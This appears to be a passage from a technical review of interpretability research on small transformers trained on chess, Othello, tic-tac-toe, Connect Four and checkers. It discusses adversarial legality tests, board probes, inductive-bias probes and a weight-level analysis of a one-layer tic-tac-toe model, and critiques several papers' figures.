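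They set up a chess game in which an opponent plays White and the model plays Black. The opponent must always move legally and wins, in effect, when the model breaks a rule. They tried five opponents:

- one that looks ahead and picks the legal move after which the model gives its likeliest illegal reply the most probability
- one that picks the move that most increases the error of a board probe attached to the model
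- one that picks the legal move the model considers least likely
- one that moves at random
- one that plays the model's own favourite legal move

Each opponent faced 24 models of 86 million parameters, trained on six datasets with four recipes. The standard recipe was next-token prediction. The second replaced the recorded move with all legal moves as the training target, giving equal probability first to every square with a movable piece and then to every square that piece could reach. This amounts to training on legality directly, even when the games come from experts. The other two recipes combined each of these with a second task, predicting the board from the model's last layer with a linear probe.

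The table compares next-token training with training on all legal options. Every game began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's training data. "Search" here is a slightly stronger version of the look-ahead opponent, which maximises the total probability of illegal replies.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games, next-token | Fails against random moves, next-token | Fails against search, next-token | Fails against search, all legal options |
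|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 million engine | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million online human | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the models was sound, and more data generally helped. Surprisingly, in the bottom two rows, next-token models trained on human or engine games were much more robust than models trained on random games. This seems to be the opposite of the Othello result.

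Balogh and Jelasity argue that the apparent soundness comes from play staying close to the training data. A model trained on good games puts most of its probability on a few good moves, which tends to lead to positions like those in its data. They tested this by starting the online-human model from random legal openings. Against the original look-ahead opponent, its failure rate rose from just under 39% to 66.7% after 10 random moves by each player, 78.5% after 20 and 86.4% after 30. This agrees with the detour results for the championship version of Othello-GPT.

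Game length probably also matters. Against random moves, the online-human model's games averaged about 50 moves when it was trained on the next token and 132 when it was trained on all legal options. A model that has learned strong play can checkmate a random opponent quickly, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

Many models also broke down suddenly after move 150, because their training data contained no games longer than that. The model trained on all legal options from 10 million random games failed in 87.4% of games against random moves. Illegal moves accounted for only 6.2 percentage points of this, and wrongly declaring the game over for 5.6. Most of the rest is probably failure past move 150. A GPT-2-style network learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for places it never reaches, so even a model with an excellent board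 representation could fail there. Balogh and Jelasity instead take the sudden breakdown as a sign that the models lack a board representation that is independent of the length of the game. Their second set of models, which used the newer LLaMA design, could sometimes continue legally past move 150, although they were less sound overall.

The search results don't depend on such late failures. The next-token model trained on 10 million random games had a 99.86% legality score, but the original look-ahead opponent forced it into an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in another 50.2%.

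A model's mistakes don't necessarily mean that it lost track of the pieces. The most common errors across the models include trying to move a piece that was blocked or couldn't answer a check, and jumping over other pieces. Balogh and Jelasity note that only moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece clearly point to a wrong board. The other errors could come from a model that represents the board correctly but applies the rules incorrectly. Search can prove that errors exist and show what triggers them, but it would also find errors in a model that replayed every move correctly and mishandled one kind of pin.

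### A board that the probe finds and the model may not use

Balogh and Jelasity also used their opponents to test whether the board that a probe reads from a model affects the model's moves. If it does, an opponent that makes the probe's board as wrong as possible should also cause many illegal moves. This opponent did make the probe less accurate, but it was weak at causing illegal moves, often worse than random play. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probe's board has no causal role in most of their models.

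Even when it succeeded, a wrong board rarely explained the illegal move. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, only 14.4% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read out. Training the model and probe together made the probe almost perfect but did not make the model's play noticeably sounder. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which small change to the last-layer activations would most affect the probe and which would most affect the move prediction. The directions of these two changes were nearly at right angles in every model.

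This is decent evidence that improving a last-layer probe does little for a model's play, but much weaker evidence that the models don't use a board. The probe reads the activations after all 12 layers, when only the final conversion to move probabilities remains. A model could represent the board in its middle layers, use it to work out the legal moves, and still have some board information at the end that no longer matters. Another reason the right angles are unsurprising is that two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. To settle whether the models use a board, researchers have to change the board representation at layers where later ones could still use it.

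### Teaching the model something new about the board

The tests so far evaluate a model on the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues instead train the model a little further on a new task and test how it generalises. If the model already groups move lists by the board position they lead to, what it learns about one list should carry over to any other list that leads to the same position.

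Their method, the inductive-bias probe, assigns each board a label of 0 or 1 at random. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled move lists and record its predictions for other lists, then repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the prediction for list *x* after training on dataset *D*, and $\phi(x)$ is again the board it leads to, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

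$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is high when the model treats two move sequences the same way if they lead to the same board, and D-IB is high when it distinguishes sequences that lead to different boards. Vafa, Chang and colleagues rescale both so that 0 means no information and 1 means perfect. A model that always gave the same answer would do well on R-IB but fail on D-IB.

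In a random sample of Othello games, two move lists almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could score well just by tracking which moves had occurred. To prevent this shortcut, the test used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same ten moves and end on the same board, and drew its examples from the positions along the way.

They trained a 12-layer transformer and four recurrent designs on 20 million games, and compared each with an untrained copy that was given only the fine-tuning. The transformer's top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. Yet learning to predict Othello moves left its R-IB almost unchanged, at 0.703 against 0.708 for the untrained copy, and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624. In all four recurrent designs, the same training raised R-IB but lowered D-IB. The training therefore often taught a network to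 ignore the order of moves, but also made it more likely to treat different boards as the same.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues suspected that the models were treating boards with the same legal next moves as equivalent. To check, they split the D-IB score by whether two different boards had the same legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 for pairs that did and 0.625 for pairs that didn't, and the other designs showed the same pattern. This supports their suspicion, though boards with the same legal moves may also tend to have more discs in common, which could itself make a model's answers more similar.

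In a second experiment, Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves calculated from a mistaken board were frequently exactly right. The researchers conclude that a model often recovers only "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves. This fits what the legal-move objective requires. The pattern was especially clear for Mamba, a modern recurrent design, which had trouble recovering complete boards. The result would be less striking if boards with the same number of errors in random places also often kept the right legal moves.

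The inductive-bias scores have a deeper problem as a measure of what a model represents. Random labels treat every board as unrelated to the others, so two boards that differ in one disc are no more likely to share a label than two that differ in 20. A network that stored each square separately and perfectly would probably still give similar boards similar answers after fine-tuning on only 100 examples, which would lower its D-IB even though it represented the complete board. The scores also depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning. Going from 10 examples to 500 raised the transformer's D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853 and lowered its R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578.

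More natural tasks give a more favourable picture. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to answer simple questions about the discs.

| Question about the board | Transformer without Othello pretraining | Transformer with Othello pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
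| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Across the five designs, those with better inductive-bias scores tended to do better on these questions, although five is a small sample for a correlation. The first row is hard to explain if pretraining gave the transformer nothing beyond the legal-move partition, because every disc counts towards the majority, including those that have no effect on the next move. Fine-tuning may have built part of the answer, since it changes the network's parameters, but the untrained copy got the same fine-tuning and was wrong about a quarter of the time.

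## A one-layer tic-tac-toe model read from its weights

If a network is small enough, a researcher can try to trace its calculation through the parameters instead of inferring it from the outputs. The July 2025 write-up quoted at the start of this report attempts this with AlphaToe, a transformer trained on tic-tac-toe. AlphaToe has one layer, so information can move between positions in the input sequence only once. The layer has eight attention heads, whose queries and keys are 32 numbers long, and an MLP of 512 neurons. Othello-GPT, by comparison, has eight layers and 16,384 neurons.

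### Complete answers instead of recorded moves

AlphaToe was trained on a subset of the 255,168 possible games. Feronato (2010) got this total in *Tic Tac Toe Artificial Intelligence* with a program that tries every legal sequence of moves. Lomont (2024) got the same total in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*.

AlphaToe's training labels divide the probability equally among the legal squares, and when the game ends they put all of it on an extra "game over" token. The model therefore sees every correct answer at every turn, whereas Othello-GPT learns from one recorded move at a time. Balogh and Jelasity similarly trained chess models on all legal options.

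The labels also make the target independent of how the author sampled the games. Suppose X holds squares 1 and 2, O holds 4 and 5, and it is X's turn (with the squares numbered row by row). X wins by playing square 3, so only one complete game continues through that move, while 72 continue through the other four free squares. A model trained on the recorded moves from a uniform sample of complete games would do best to give square 3 a probability of 1/73, or 1.4%. AlphaToe's label gives it 20%, the same as every other free square.

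Good performance on games outside the training subset would be weak evidence that the model had learned general rules. Lomont found that all possible games pass through only 5,478 positions, so a new game consists mostly of positions the model has already seen. A program that never loses needs a table of only 96 entries. Because stored answers can cover much of a game this small, there is good reason to examine the weights.

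### What the game-over token adds

While the game is going, the legal moves are the empty squares. If training had scored only the predictions that came before a move, a model could have reached the lowest possible loss without distinguishing X from O.

Predicting the game-over token requires information about who holds which square after each of moves 5 to 8, because the model must compute whether the last move completed a line. After the ninth move, ownership no longer matters because the board is full and the game is over either way.

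Feronato's counts make it possible to estimate how much this is worth. If a share *p* of games end at a given move, a model that knows only the number of moves played should give the game-over token probability *p*. Its average loss is then higher than a perfect model's by

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The last column of the table gives this extra loss for random play, in which all sequences of the same length are equally likely.

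| Moves played | Possible sequences | Won on the last move | Share won | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,120 | 1,440 | 9.5% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 54,720 | 5,328 | 9.7% | 0.32 |
| 7 | 148,176 | 47,952 | 32.4% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 200,448 | 72,576 | 36.2% | 0.65 |

Knowing which squares are taken, but not by whom, helps only slightly. After five moves, it lowers the extra loss from 0.31 to 0.28 nats. Removing the rest requires knowing which player took each square.

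AlphaToe learned not to repeat moves before it learned to detect wins. This order fits how much each skill reduces the loss. Over a whole random game, avoiding occupied squares reduces the loss by about 4.6 nats compared with spreading the probability over all nine squares, while recognising wins reduces it by at most about 1.5. If all complete games are equally common in the data, the reductions are about 5.5 and 1.1 nats. Avoiding repeats is also simpler, since the network only has to lower the score of each square that has appeared, whereas a win depends on three squares together.

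Recognising the end of the game is part of knowing the rules, since no move is legal after a win. Still, the player tracking comes from this one part of the target, and someone who hears that AlphaToe learned "only" to predict legal moves would probably picture a model that lists free squares. In the Connect-4 variant that Vafa and colleagues describe, which has no early end, even a perfect predictor has to count the discs in each column but can ignore their colours. The most direct test for tic-tac-toe would be to train a second AlphaToe on the same games without the game-over token. If it still separated the two players, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

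The author writes that half of won games end on the eighth move, but this seems to be wrong. In the full enumeration, 72,576 of 209,088 won games do, or 34.7%. Random play makes short games more common, which lowers the share to 22.9%. The author's sample may have contained unusually many eighth-move wins. The figure may also come from an indexing slip, since 50.1% of all complete games, including draws, last nine moves, and programmers who count from zero would call the ninth move number 8. The error doesn't affect the account of the mechanism, because the mix of games changes how often the model trains on each kind of ending but not the correct answer for a given position.

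### How one head separates the players

These two games show why a one-layer model has to treat the players' moves differently when it gathers them:

| Game | Moves | Squares held by X | Result after five moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X1, O4, X2, O5, X3 | 1, 2, 3 | X has won |
| B | X1, O2, X4, O5, X3 | 1, 3, 4 | play continues |

Both games fill the same five squares and end with the same move. A head that attends evenly gives each move a weight of 0.2. If the network adds each square's vector to a vector for its place in the sequence, the head returns the same average for both games. An MLP that received only this average and the last move would have to give both games the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them.

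One attention head in AlphaToe attends evenly until a win becomes possible and then separates the two players' moves. It can distinguish the players using the position vectors, because nobody passes in tic-tac-toe, so X always makes the odd-numbered moves and O the even-numbered ones. The learned position vectors do split into odd and even groups.

To see how the head uses this split, the author applied singular value decomposition to its query matrix, which turns the residual stream into queries. The method breaks a matrix into simple pieces, ordered by size, each of which measures the input along one direction and writes the result along another:

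$$W_Q=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction that piece *i* measures, $u_i$ is the direction it writes to, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The author found that the two players' late moves lie on opposite sides along the leading direction, $v_1$, and that early moves lie near zero.

If the leading piece accounts for most of the query, the score that decides how much position *t* attends to position *j* is roughly

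$$q_t\cdot k_j \approx \sigma_1\,(v_1\cdot x_t)\,(u_1\cdot k_j),$$

where $x_t$ is the residual stream at position *t*. Early in the game, $v_1\cdot x_t$ is close to zero, so every earlier move gets about the same score and the head attends evenly. Later it is clearly positive or negative. If the keys also differ by player, the head then favours one player's moves.

Game A shows how this works, using invented scores. After four moves all the scores are 0, so each move has a weight of 0.25. After the fifth, suppose that X's three moves score +1 and O's two score −1, once the network has divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Each of X's moves now gets a weight of

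$$\frac{e^{1}}{3e^{1}+2e^{-1}}\approx 0.306,$$

and each of O's gets 0.041. The top row consists of squares 1, 2 and 3, whose weights add up to 0.92 in game A. In game B, where O holds square 2, they add up to only 0.65. With even attention the total would have been 0.6 in both. A neuron in the MLP that responded only to totals above 0.8 would therefore detect the win in game A and stay silent in game B.

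After the sixth move the query would have the opposite sign, and the head would favour O's moves. This helps because only the player who has just moved can have completed a line. The neuron's cutoff would also have to change during the game, because after seven moves X has four squares sharing the weight, and with the same scores a completed line adds up to only 0.68. The MLP could adjust the cutoff using the position vector, which encodes the move number.

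A network built this way would need only about eight neurons to detect wins, one for each line. It is unknown whether AlphaToe works this way, because the analysis of the model explains one attention head but not how the MLP combines three squares into a line to detect a win.

### How much the weights establish

The head changes just when separating the players becomes useful, which supports the idea that it helps detect wins. This change could have arisen without the network learning a switch. Separating the players earlier wouldn't lower the loss on the early predictions, so there was little pressure during training to push the early positions along the leading direction, and they may have stayed near zero.

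Analysing the query matrix alone can also mislead for a technical reason. The attention scores depend only on the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, where $W_K$ produces the keys. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix *M* and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of *M* leaves every score unchanged. But this generally changes the singular directions of $W_Q$, so its leading direction partly reflects which of many equivalent matrices training happened to produce. A strong query direction may also have no effect if the keys hardly vary along the matching direction. Decomposing the product would avoid both problems.

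The author did not intervene on the singular direction. One could do so by removing the component along $v_1$ from the input to the head's queries and running the model again. If the account is right, the model should start to miss wins or report false ones after moves 5 to 8, but should still list the empty squares correctly. If nothing changed, either the direction would be irrelevant or some of the seven unexplained heads would also be separating the players. Tic-tac-toe has only 549,946 move sequences, including the empty one and finished games, so a researcher could check the altered model on every possible input.

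Othello-GPT is loosely comparable. The forum post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports that most of its attention heads also favour the moves of one player. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has no game-over token, but which discs a move can flank depends on who owns them. So the game-over token isn't the only thing that can lead a network to separate the players, and in both games separating them helps the network predict its target.

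### Other models of small board games

In *Transformers Learn Transition Dynamics when Trained to Predict Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained 12 eight-layer transformers on ordinary Connect Four, which ends when a player gets four in a row. The transformers had to predict the moves of computer players that were trying to win, so this was not a legal-move objective. Half of the models learned from players trained by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate how good each move is. The other half learned from players that used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a move's value by playing out many continuations.

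Chen and colleagues then trained probes to read the players' estimates for the seven columns from the transformers' activations. For the tree-search games recorded as columns, the mean squared error of a nonlinear probe fell from 0.0416 after the first layer to 0.0195 after the last. Their baseline, a probe trained on random vectors, had an error of about 1.43. This is a very poor baseline, because the tree-search values lie between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25.

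The improvement between layers is better evidence that the network computes something related to the values, though legality could explain part of the improvement. Chen and colleagues set the value of a full column to zero, so a probe can lower its error just by reading which columns are full.

Their results for picking the best column are odd. On the tree-search games, probes on the first layer's output picked the wrong column 3.46% of the time, whether the probe was linear or nonlinear and whether the transcript gave columns or coordinates. This exact agreement suggests that these probes made the same prediction everywhere. Probes on later layers mostly did worse, with error rates as high as 9.6%.

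None of this confirms or contradicts the account of AlphaToe. Chen and colleagues didn't probe for who held each cell or whether the game had ended, and they didn't intervene on the activations. Representing the value of a move would also help their models predict what a strong player will do, but it wouldn't help AlphaToe match its labels, which treat all free squares alike.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) also studies tic-tac-toe, but in language models that were trained first on text and then on the game with reinforcement learning. The researchers analyzed these models with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn, without labels, to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on activations from general text rather than from tic-tac-toe, because earlier work had found that a narrow training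 set can produce features that look clean but reflect the data more than the model. The same concern would apply to using sparse autoencoders on AlphaToe, which was trained only on tic-tac-toe.

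## Reading the board from the model's activations

Othello-GPT is too large to interpret weight by weight, an approach that partly worked for AlphaToe. Researchers have mostly started from its activations instead, testing whether a simple calculation can recover the contents of each square from the 512 numbers in the residual stream.

### How a probe works

A probe for one square takes the residual stream *x* after some layer and returns three probabilities, one each for empty, black and white. The simplest kind is linear:

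$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx),$$

where *W* is a 3×512 matrix and softmax is the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities. To train the probe, a researcher runs Othello-GPT on many games, replays the same games with an ordinary program to get the true board after each move, and adjusts *W* until the probabilities match the true contents of the square. Othello-GPT's own parameters stay fixed throughout. Li and colleagues trained their probes on four fifths of the positions and measured errors on the rest.

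A probe's error rate means little by itself, because part of the board is easy to predict. Averaged over a whole game, discs fill a little more than half the squares, so a probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colours at random would be wrong about 27% of the time. Only an error rate well below 27% suggests that the probe has extracted much information about colour.

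Li and colleagues tried linear probes and two-layer probes, which have a layer of hidden units and so can respond to conjunctions. The table gives the error rates for both kinds in percent.

| After layer | Linear probe, synthetic version | Two-layer probe, synthetic version | Two-layer probe, championship version | Two-layer probe, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
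| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 11.4 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 12.4 | 26.4 |

The random network has the same design but untrained parameters. Its error rate is close to that of the coin-tossing probe. This is expected because, although even random attention heads pass on some trace of which moves have occurred, nothing in the network computes which discs flip.

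If the probes always distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, the best linear probe on the synthetic version identifies the colour of only about 62% of discs correctly. The best two-layer probe gets about 97% right on the synthetic version and 82% on the championship version. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

### Mine and yours

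Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, again used linear probes, but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than black or white. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the model trained on synthetic games. With black/white labels, their best linear probe reached 75.0% and their best two-layer probe reached 98.7%.

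The difference comes down to one multiplication. Let *m* be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *p* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *p* are equal, so its colour is the product *mp*. A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, and no weighted sum of *m* and *p* gives their product. Two hidden units are enough, though. If ReLU(*z*) means *z* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise, then

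$$\text{ReLU}(m+p-1) + \text{ReLU}(-m-p-1)$$

is 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The two-layer probes could therefore have read *m* and *p* from the activations and supplied the last step themselves.

Mine/yours coding suits a network that has to predict Black's legal moves at one position and White's at the next. The flanking rule is the same for both players, so one set of computations can serve for both. With black/white coding, the network would need a second set or would have to factor in whose turn it is each time. Mine/yours coding does change every disc's label after every move, which would be tiresome for a person replaying a game. This is less of a problem for a transformer, because each position has its own residual stream and the board there needn't be an edited copy of the previous one.

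The coding depends on knowing who moves next, which is harder to determine after a pass because the input doesn't mark passes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the model's top choice was legal in 99.94% of all positions but 98.67% of those after a pass.

Two entries in Nanda and colleagues' accuracy table look wrong, though neither affects the main result. The first figure for the mine/yours probe is 90.9%, in a column where the black/white probes score 62% to 63%. If that column is for the token vectors before the first layer, which contain only the latest move and its place in the game, no probe could get near 90%. The mine/yours row probably begins one layer later than the others. Their probe on a random network scores only 34% to 37%, less than the roughly 47% it would get by always answering "empty". Li and colleagues' random network, at about 74%, is a more believable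 comparison.

Nanda and colleagues also probed for simpler and stranger facts than disc colour. A probe for whether a square was empty scored 76.8% before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% straight after them. The improvement comes as early as one could expect, because those heads are the first part of the network that can gather information from earlier moves.

Another probe predicted which discs the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would have high accuracy. The researchers instead used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flipped discs and wrongly flags few others. The score rose from 74.8% in the earliest layer they tested to a peak of 97.1%. The current board alone doesn't show which of the opponent's discs have just changed sides. Nanda and colleagues call the encoding unexpected,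 since a list of flips is mainly useful for replaying a game move by move, and the network has too few layers to do that.

The linear probes also indicate that the network represents more than the legal-move partition, a possibility the theory left open. Cao and colleagues trained their own mine/yours probes and got 99.48% accuracy after the seventh layer, over 58 positions in each of 1,000 games. Even if every error fell in the last ten of those positions, the probes would still have read about 97% of the squares correctly there, and so late in the game there are far too few possible sets of legal moves to specify so many colours. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops towards the end of the game, but the network must still hold much more information about the discs than can be inferred from the current legal moves.

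### How much a good score proves

The move list determines the board, so the network's input already contains all the information about the board. Garg cites the general result that no representation can carry more information about a target than its input does. A probe can only show that the network has made this information easier to read, and how much easier depends on what the probe can compute.

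A common objection to probing is that a sufficiently powerful probe might learn the task from its training labels, and so get the right answer from activations that contain little more than a record of the input. This partly applies to Li and colleagues' two-layer probe, which may well have done the final multiplication. But a probe of the same kind was far from accurate at predicting colours from a random network, so it couldn't have worked out the flips alone. The success of the linear mine/yours probes is stronger evidence against the objection, because linear probes can't multiply features together.

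Linear probes can still add up clues about the board, and a random network isn't a very demanding comparison. Many discs keep the colour they had when a player placed them, so a probe could score well by reading who played where. Garg measured how well this works with a baseline that uses, for every square, whether anyone has played there, which player did so and how many moves ago, along with the move number and the square's position. The baseline never simulates a flip, so it describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

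Garg trained several kinds of classifier on these facts and took the best one's accuracy as the "floor". The "ceiling" is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The adjusted score is the share of the gap between them that a probe closes:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it recovers everything the baseline misses.

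| Coding | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Ceiling | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white | linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.30 |
| Black/white | nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Mine/yours | linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Mine/yours | nonlinear | 0.985 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.92 |

Baseline accuracy is high mostly because empty squares are easy to predict. On occupied squares alone, the mine/yours baseline is right only 65% of the time, so flips matter a great deal. A weaker baseline that uses only the square and the move number is right 62% of the time overall.

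With black/white labels, the linear probe does worse than a baseline that has no access to the network. This is a weakness of the probe, but it doesn't mean the network lacks the information, since a linear probe on the same network reaches 0.986 with mine/yours labels. Garg also trained linear probes on the baseline facts with and without the activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989 for mine/yours labels but barely changed it for black/white labels, from 0.768 to 0.767.

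The 0.45 for the nonlinear black/white probe is probably too low, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes the scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best two-layer probe was 98.3% accurate, which would give an adjusted score of about 0.91 if their games had the same baseline. The same rough calculation gives about 0.5 for the championship version, though nobody has measured the baseline on human games. If that figure is about right, the championship network has recovered far less of what flipping does to the board.

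Garg also acknowledges that a baseline with some rough rules for guessing flips would score higher. The adjusted score therefore doesn't distinguish a network that replays the game from one that combines hundreds of local rules, which is what Lin and colleagues suspect Othello-GPT does. Either way, Othello-GPT computes most of the effects of flipping, and a linear probe can recover the result from its activations.

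A failed probe may prove even less than a successful one. Li and colleagues used a held-out test set and a random-network control, but they were still wrong about whether the representation was linear, because their probe looked for black and white pieces, the categories that seem natural to people. Nanda and colleagues describe this danger as "projecting our preconceptions". Their example is a physics model in which the square root of some neuron's output is the distance between two objects. This could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square, depending on which quantity the researcher had in mind.

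None of these controls shows that later layers use what the probe reads, which takes experiments that edit the activations.

### Splitting the board into squares and colours

Linear probes for a whole board produce 192 separate directions in the residual stream, three for each square. Nothing in them says that "mine on C4" and "mine on C5" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that builds in the distinction between squares and their contents. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each of the three possible contents. From the activations *h* it computes a matrix *B* with a linear map, and then scores each combination as

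$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c, \qquad B = M(h).$$

With 52 numbers per square and two for the contents, the probe reached 99% accuracy after the seventh layer. The square vectors also formed a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 192 linear directions may be projections of a more structured representation.

The evidence for this is more modest than it first appears. The new probe has 56,582 parameters, about 58% of the linear probes' 98,304. But adding the same constant to all three scores doesn't change the softmax output, so a third of the linear probes' parameters are redundant. The new probe's parameter count is about 86% of the remaining 65,536.

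Lee and colleagues also report that they could recover the ordinary linear probes almost perfectly from a version with 64 numbers per square. A close match was expected, because the design can express any set of linear probes when it has that many numbers per square and at least two for the contents. Their finding that the contents need at least two numbers was also inevitable. With only one, the three contents would lie along a line, and the middle one could never score highest.

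That leaves the reduction from 64 numbers to 52 and the board-like arrangement of the square vectors. Cao and colleagues compared the two designs after the sixth layer under identical training conditions. The tensor product probe scored 99.20% and the linear probe scored 99.37%, so the squares share some structure, though the saving is small. The arrangement needs careful interpretation, because the vectors can be stretched or skewed without changing any score if *M* is adjusted to compensate. Cao and colleagues saw this with the content vectors, where an angle changed from 131° to 105° between training runs of equal accuracy.

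### Other language models and another game

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that didn't rely on probes. They point out that probes can pick up spurious correlations and that separate classifiers for each square don't show how a network arranges the whole board. They trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on 2 million games, the rate was between 7% and 17%. Pretraining on text often made the models worse at Othello, so knowledge of language doesn't seem to explain the results.

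To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard took the final-layer activations of two models on Othello games and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. The supervised version used matching pairs of activations from 1,000 games. The unsupervised version, which had no pairs, trained the map against a second network that tried to tell mapped activations from real ones, and then refined the result. They reported the average cosine similarity after mapping. Cosine similarity is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction.

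They conclude that the models reach "up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding" and that this is considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. The measurements don't support this. The comparison measures cosine similarity between two networks and never uses the true board, so it doesn't measure accuracy about the board. The highest figure in their results table is 97.2%, for Bart and Mistral, and others are as low as 72.6%.

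The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games each. At that stage, Bart's top choice on synthetic games was illegal 31.7% of the time and Mistral's 34.4%, so an accurate representation of the board can hardly explain their similarity. They might agree because both represent the latest move and the stage of the game, or because each network's activations share a large common component. Mapping two untrained networks onto each other would have helped to rule this out, but Yuan and Søgaard report no such control. The same pair also scored only 79.1% with supervision, which is odd because the method then had more information.

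The study does establish that several kinds of transformer can learn to predict legal moves given enough data. Yuan and Søgaard also show, for a few positions, that the square whose vector is most similar to that of the model's top predicted move is usually next to it on the board. This fits the arrangement that Lee and colleagues found, but a handful of examples is weak evidence.

The results for checkers are weaker and more puzzling. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained transformers of up to eight layers to predict game records one character at a time, so the models also had to learn how characters combine into the names of squares. One dataset had 22,607 human games and the other had 16 million random ones. The researchers then used linear mine/yours probes to read the state of the 32 playable squares from the models' activations.

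| Eight-layer model | Probe accuracy after layer 1 | Best layer | After layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 78.3% | 86.6% (layer 7) | 84.8% |
| Trained on random games | 73.8% | 87.2% (layer 6) | 83.5% |
| Random parameters | 74.5% | 75.7% (layer 8) | 75.7% |

Training clearly improves accuracy, but only by about 11 percentage points, and the probes still get roughly one square in eight wrong. A baseline like Garg's would help interpret this result. Its accuracy could be quite high, because checkers notation gives the squares a piece leaves and lands on, and pieces never change colour, so the main things to work out are the captures.

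The model trained on random games produced very few valid moves, yet its probes did as well as those on the model trained on human games, whose moves were almost all legal. Joshi and colleagues ended a game at the first wrong character and discarded everything after it, which may partly explain this mismatch. A model could also represent the pieces reasonably well but get the rules or the notation wrong. The probes don't distinguish kings, which can move backwards, from ordinary pieces, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model has all the information it needs to determine which moves are legal. Joshi and colleagues ran no interventions and call their probe evidence a "weak signal".

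### Probing for broken rules

All the probes so far, except the one for flipped discs, test for the state of a board. Cao and colleagues asked whether Othello-GPT's activations also show that a move has broken a rule, even though the network never saw an illegal move in training.

They distinguished three kinds of illegal move, one for each condition of a legal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without flanking any discs, and making a move that only the other player could make. For each test position, they replaced the real move with an illegal one of each kind where the board allowed it, so the sequences they compared differed only in the last token. They then applied linear probes to the residual stream at that token, after the sixth layer.

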